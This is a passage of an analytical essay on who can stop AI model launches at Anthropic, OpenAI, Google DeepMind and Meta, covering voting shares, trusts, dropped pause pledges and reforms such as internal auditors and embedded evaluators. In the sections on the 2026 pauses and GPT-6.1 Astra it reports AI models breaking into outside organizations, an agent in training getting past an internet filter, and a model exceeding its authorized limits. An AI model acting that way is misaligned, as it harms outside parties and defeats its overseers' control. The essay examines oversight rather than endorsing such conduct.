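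In a launch decision, the founders' roles as executives matter more than their shareholder votes. Amodei doesn't need 50.1% of the shareholder vote to approve a release, but the vote matters if someone tries to overrule or replace the people who approved it.

Anthropic's listing may also have given some staff the ability to sue the company. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against its purpose if they own at least 2% of its shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At the 24 November price, $2 million is about 24,400 Anthropic shares, which one long-serving employee might own. An employee who sued would probably lose, because the law defers to directors who made an informed decision without a personal interest in it. But the suit could force the company to explain its decision to a judge.

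### What Anthropic's employee shares can do

Anthropic has also created Class E shares for employees other than the founders. According to the cover of its prospectus, these shares have no economic rights and can vote "only on certain limited matters", which the cover does not list. Popular AI describes these matters as "specified protections". Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that employees would cast tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

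thezvi, who went through the filing in detail, goes further. He reads it as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them, and he says that employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. The cover doesn't settle whether he is right about the trust. It gives the trust "generally" the authority to elect and remove its directors, which leaves room for exceptions. His reading would fit the phrase "specified protections" if Class E exists partly to protect the trust, so that the founders can't set it aside without the employees' agreement.

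In that case employees could veto a narrow kind of decision by refusing to help the founders override the trust. Nothing in these accounts suggests that employees could call a vote on whether to release a model.

The votes would also be very unequal. An early engineer who had pledged 50,000 shares would have about ten times as many votes as an evaluator who had pledged 5,000. Recent hires have fewer vested shares and can pledge a smaller fraction of them, so many of those testing the newest models would have few votes.

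The founders and staff might use this power against caution. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff threatened to leave and helped to restore the chief executive whom its board had removed. If Anthropic's directors dismissed Amodei over safety and most employees were as loyal to him, the employees might be able to reverse the decision by voting, without threatening to quit. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors during OpenAI's crisis that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. His answer is less reassuring to an employee who hopes the board could dismiss a reckless chief executive than it was to investors.

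### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams have no comparable trust or foundation above them. Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, Google's publicly traded parent company. Its leaders negotiated for years for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one, The Wall Street Journal reported. Internal councils review its models, and Alphabet's executives and board make the final decisions. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's shareholder votes. The shares Google grants employees are Class C, which carry no votes.

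Control is simpler still at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg runs the company, chairs its board and has about 60% of the votes, according to Webull. If a staff concern reaches him, he can stop any launch the same day. But he also owns more of the company than anyone else, and nobody can remove him against his will. Shareholders can sue, and in October 2026 they challenged a plan to preserve his control, but such suits concern what shareholders are owed and rarely product safety.

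| Who could act | Gains from a release? | Can stop a launch? | Known to have done so over a staff concern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Probably, as staff who hold equity | No, it recommends | Not publicly known |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Indirectly, through the foundation's stake | Yes | It won't say |
| Anthropic's trust | No | Only by changing the board | No public case |
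| Anthropic's directors | Some own shares | Yes | Not publicly known |
| Alphabet's executives and board | Yes | Yes | Not publicly known |
| Mark Zuckerberg at Meta | Yes | Yes | Not publicly known |

The body in the table least affected by conflicts of interest also has the least direct power. OpenAI's committee comes closest to having both independence and authority, so it is frustrating that it has said nothing about its own record.

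### Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge

Anthropic's directors and trustees had a chance to defend a costly commitment in February 2026. The company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but under its new policy it would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor. OpenAI had already made a similar exception in 2025, when it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

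The best explanation for Anthropic dropping the pledge is Jared Kaplan's, that pausing alone would achieve little while competitors kept going. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Department of War that month, but dropping the pledge would not have given the department the terms it wanted.

Anthropic's board and trust did not stop the company from dropping the pledge. Its earlier policy required the board to approve any changes after consulting the trust, so either these bodies accepted the change or their objections failed. The trust did not yet have a majority on the board. It gained one on 14 April, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, according to an anonymous essay called *the trust*. Its directors have shown no public sign of trying to restore the pledge since then. They may agree with Kaplan or see their job differently. thezvi thinks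 the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

It isn't publicly known whether employees objected before the change. If they did, they failed to stop it, and the change removed a rule they could have cited in later objections.

### The pauses of summer 2026

Both companies later held back some training without any such pledge. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during badly configured tests. It halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

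OpenAI paused more of its work. It announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

On 20 September, an agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other tool-use training and testing of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

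Incidents explain these pauses better than staff pressure does. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees had reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring, much the same weakness involved in the attack. OpenAI continued testing after the warning and stopped for weeks only after the attack.

Publicity probably contributed too. Hugging Face had revealed the attack before OpenAI came forward, so OpenAI could not have fixed the problem quietly. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it reason to look careful. Staff may have influenced how long the pauses lasted or what they covered, since by September many were urging executives to slow down. But there appears to be no public account of who proposed each pause or whether a board committee ordered any of them.

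In June, OpenAI's on-call employees saw a warning about agents under test and let the test continue. In September, the company stopped a training run because an agent had contacted a chatbot, although the contact did far less harm than the attack in July. OpenAI employees who raise an alarm may therefore find it easier to get a run stopped than they would have in June, at least while the attack is recent.

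### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the best candidate for a staff check that worked. The company had planned to release the model in October. It shelved the release after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters.

Someone at OpenAI ran those tests and reported a result their employer would not have liked. The result reached people who could act on it, and the decision changed. No outside attack forced the change, because the model had not been released.

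However, the earlier incidents made the decision much easier. OpenAI had just announced that it was pausing work on its most capable models. Releasing a model that had exceeded its authority in tests would have been hard to defend to Congress, customers or its own employees.

It would help to know whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended holding the model back, whether Altman agreed at once, and whether the Safety and Security Committee would have stopped him if he hadn't. If executives acted on the evaluators' evidence without being told to, OpenAI's culture may be healthier than David Robinson believed. If the committee had to insist, it has real power. Either would be good news for staff, but they would need to take their next concern to executives in the first case and to the committee in the second.

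### Whether founder control protects safety

Anthropic's founders can argue that their special share protects everyone who wants the company to be careful. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the share was meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure. Without it, an investor who thought Anthropic too cautious could buy shares, win over other shareholders and try to change the company's direction. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, and some investors might be impatient with that.

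In June, Fortune reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate an important part of the company's structure. The headline called this power a "kill switch". The founders' share limits outside investors to 49.9% of any general vote, which makes it much harder for them to get their way. Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside holders, have no general votes.

But founder control can't remove commercial pressure. Zinner reports that Anthropic must pay about $70.7 billion under its contracts in the year after 30 September, mostly for computing power. Some suppliers also have rights over when it can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. A long pause would reduce revenue while those payments were still due. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from its share sales, so it could afford a short pause. But a founder who wanted a much longer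 one would have to convince the company's creditors as well as his colleagues.

The founders also have their own interests. Each still holds shares worth more than $19 billion, though they have promised to give most of their equity away. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. If the founders became reckless or misjudged a danger, ordinary shareholders could not outvote them.

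How much staff have lost depends on how shareholders would have used that vote. Investors have rarely asked AI companies to slow down, so they were unlikely to support an evaluator who raised concerns. The trust is the more important check, because its directors can remove a chief executive who ignores a serious warning. Founder control is defensible as long as they can do that. If thezvi is right that the founders can override the trust with the employees' help, then whether founder control is defensible depends on how willing employees would be to refuse that help.

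### Giving the board an auditor of its own

Several proposed reforms aim to give better information to the people who already have power, without changing who owns the company. One is an internal audit team, made up of employees who report to the board instead of management and check whether the company follows its own rules. The legal scholar Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024) that such a team could give directors a more accurate picture of risk and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

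This would have helped Ana in the version of her story where a weekly summary reduced her finding to half a line. An auditor could have read her original note and taken it to a director that evening. Anthropic's audit committee would be a natural recipient for such reports because all its members are independent directors, according to Financial Express. But Anthropic may not have to appoint an internal auditor. It listed on Nasdaq, which, unlike the New York Stock Exchange, does not require companies to have an internal audit function.

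The board would have to hire the auditor and set her pay, or she would face the same pressures as the people she audits. A large grant of shares would also give her a reason to find nothing wrong. Auditors are best at checking whether someone followed a rule. If a company has run every test its framework requires and the results are ambiguous, an auditor can't say whether it should launch.

### Outside reviews with confidential interviews

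An outside reviewer could compare a company's safety framework with what it did. Anthropic promised in 2024 to commission such a review about once a year. The review would be much more useful if it included confidential interviews with staff, because documents may show that a test took place but not that the evaluators had only a third of the time they needed. Little Harbor Consultants did something similar at the Millstone nuclear plant.

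The reviewer would need to speak to many people across several teams, so managers couldn't easily guess who had complained. She could also count how many concerns staff had raised and how many had changed a decision. Outsiders might trust her figures more than the company's own.

A yearly review would come too late to stop most launches. It would help mainly by changing how executives treat the next concern. Its main weakness is that the company would normally choose and pay the reviewer, as polluting factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. Millstone's owner also hired its reviewer, Little Harbor, but a regulator had ordered it to.

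### How far the embedded evaluator pledges have been kept

Embedded evaluators could examine a problem while there is still time to act. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to bring them in, and by late November one company had made more visible progress than the other.

OpenAI has partly kept its promise. It has signed agreements with four assessors, but they get less access than Altman pledged, and Apollo Research's team will stay for only four months. Anthropic, which made its promise first, says its staff may already share most information with METR, apart from model designs. thezvi took its October prospectus to mean that it still intends to bring in embedded evaluators, but there appears to be no public list of agreements like OpenAI's that would show whether it has done so.

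Even full access would not give evaluators authority over a release. If Ana told an embedded evaluator about the missing logs, the evaluator could repeat her test and confirm that the fault was real. That would help a great deal if executives doubted Ana, but less if they believed her and had decided to launch anyway, because no assessor has the power to hold a release under the agreements as publicly described.

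OpenAI could fill this gap without changing its ownership. It could let embedded evaluators take urgent findings straight to the Safety and Security Committee, which already has the power to stop a launch, and require the committee to answer in writing before the model launches. The committee could still decide that the model was safe enough, but Ana and the evaluator would know that the committee had read their evidence, and the company would have a record of why it went ahead.
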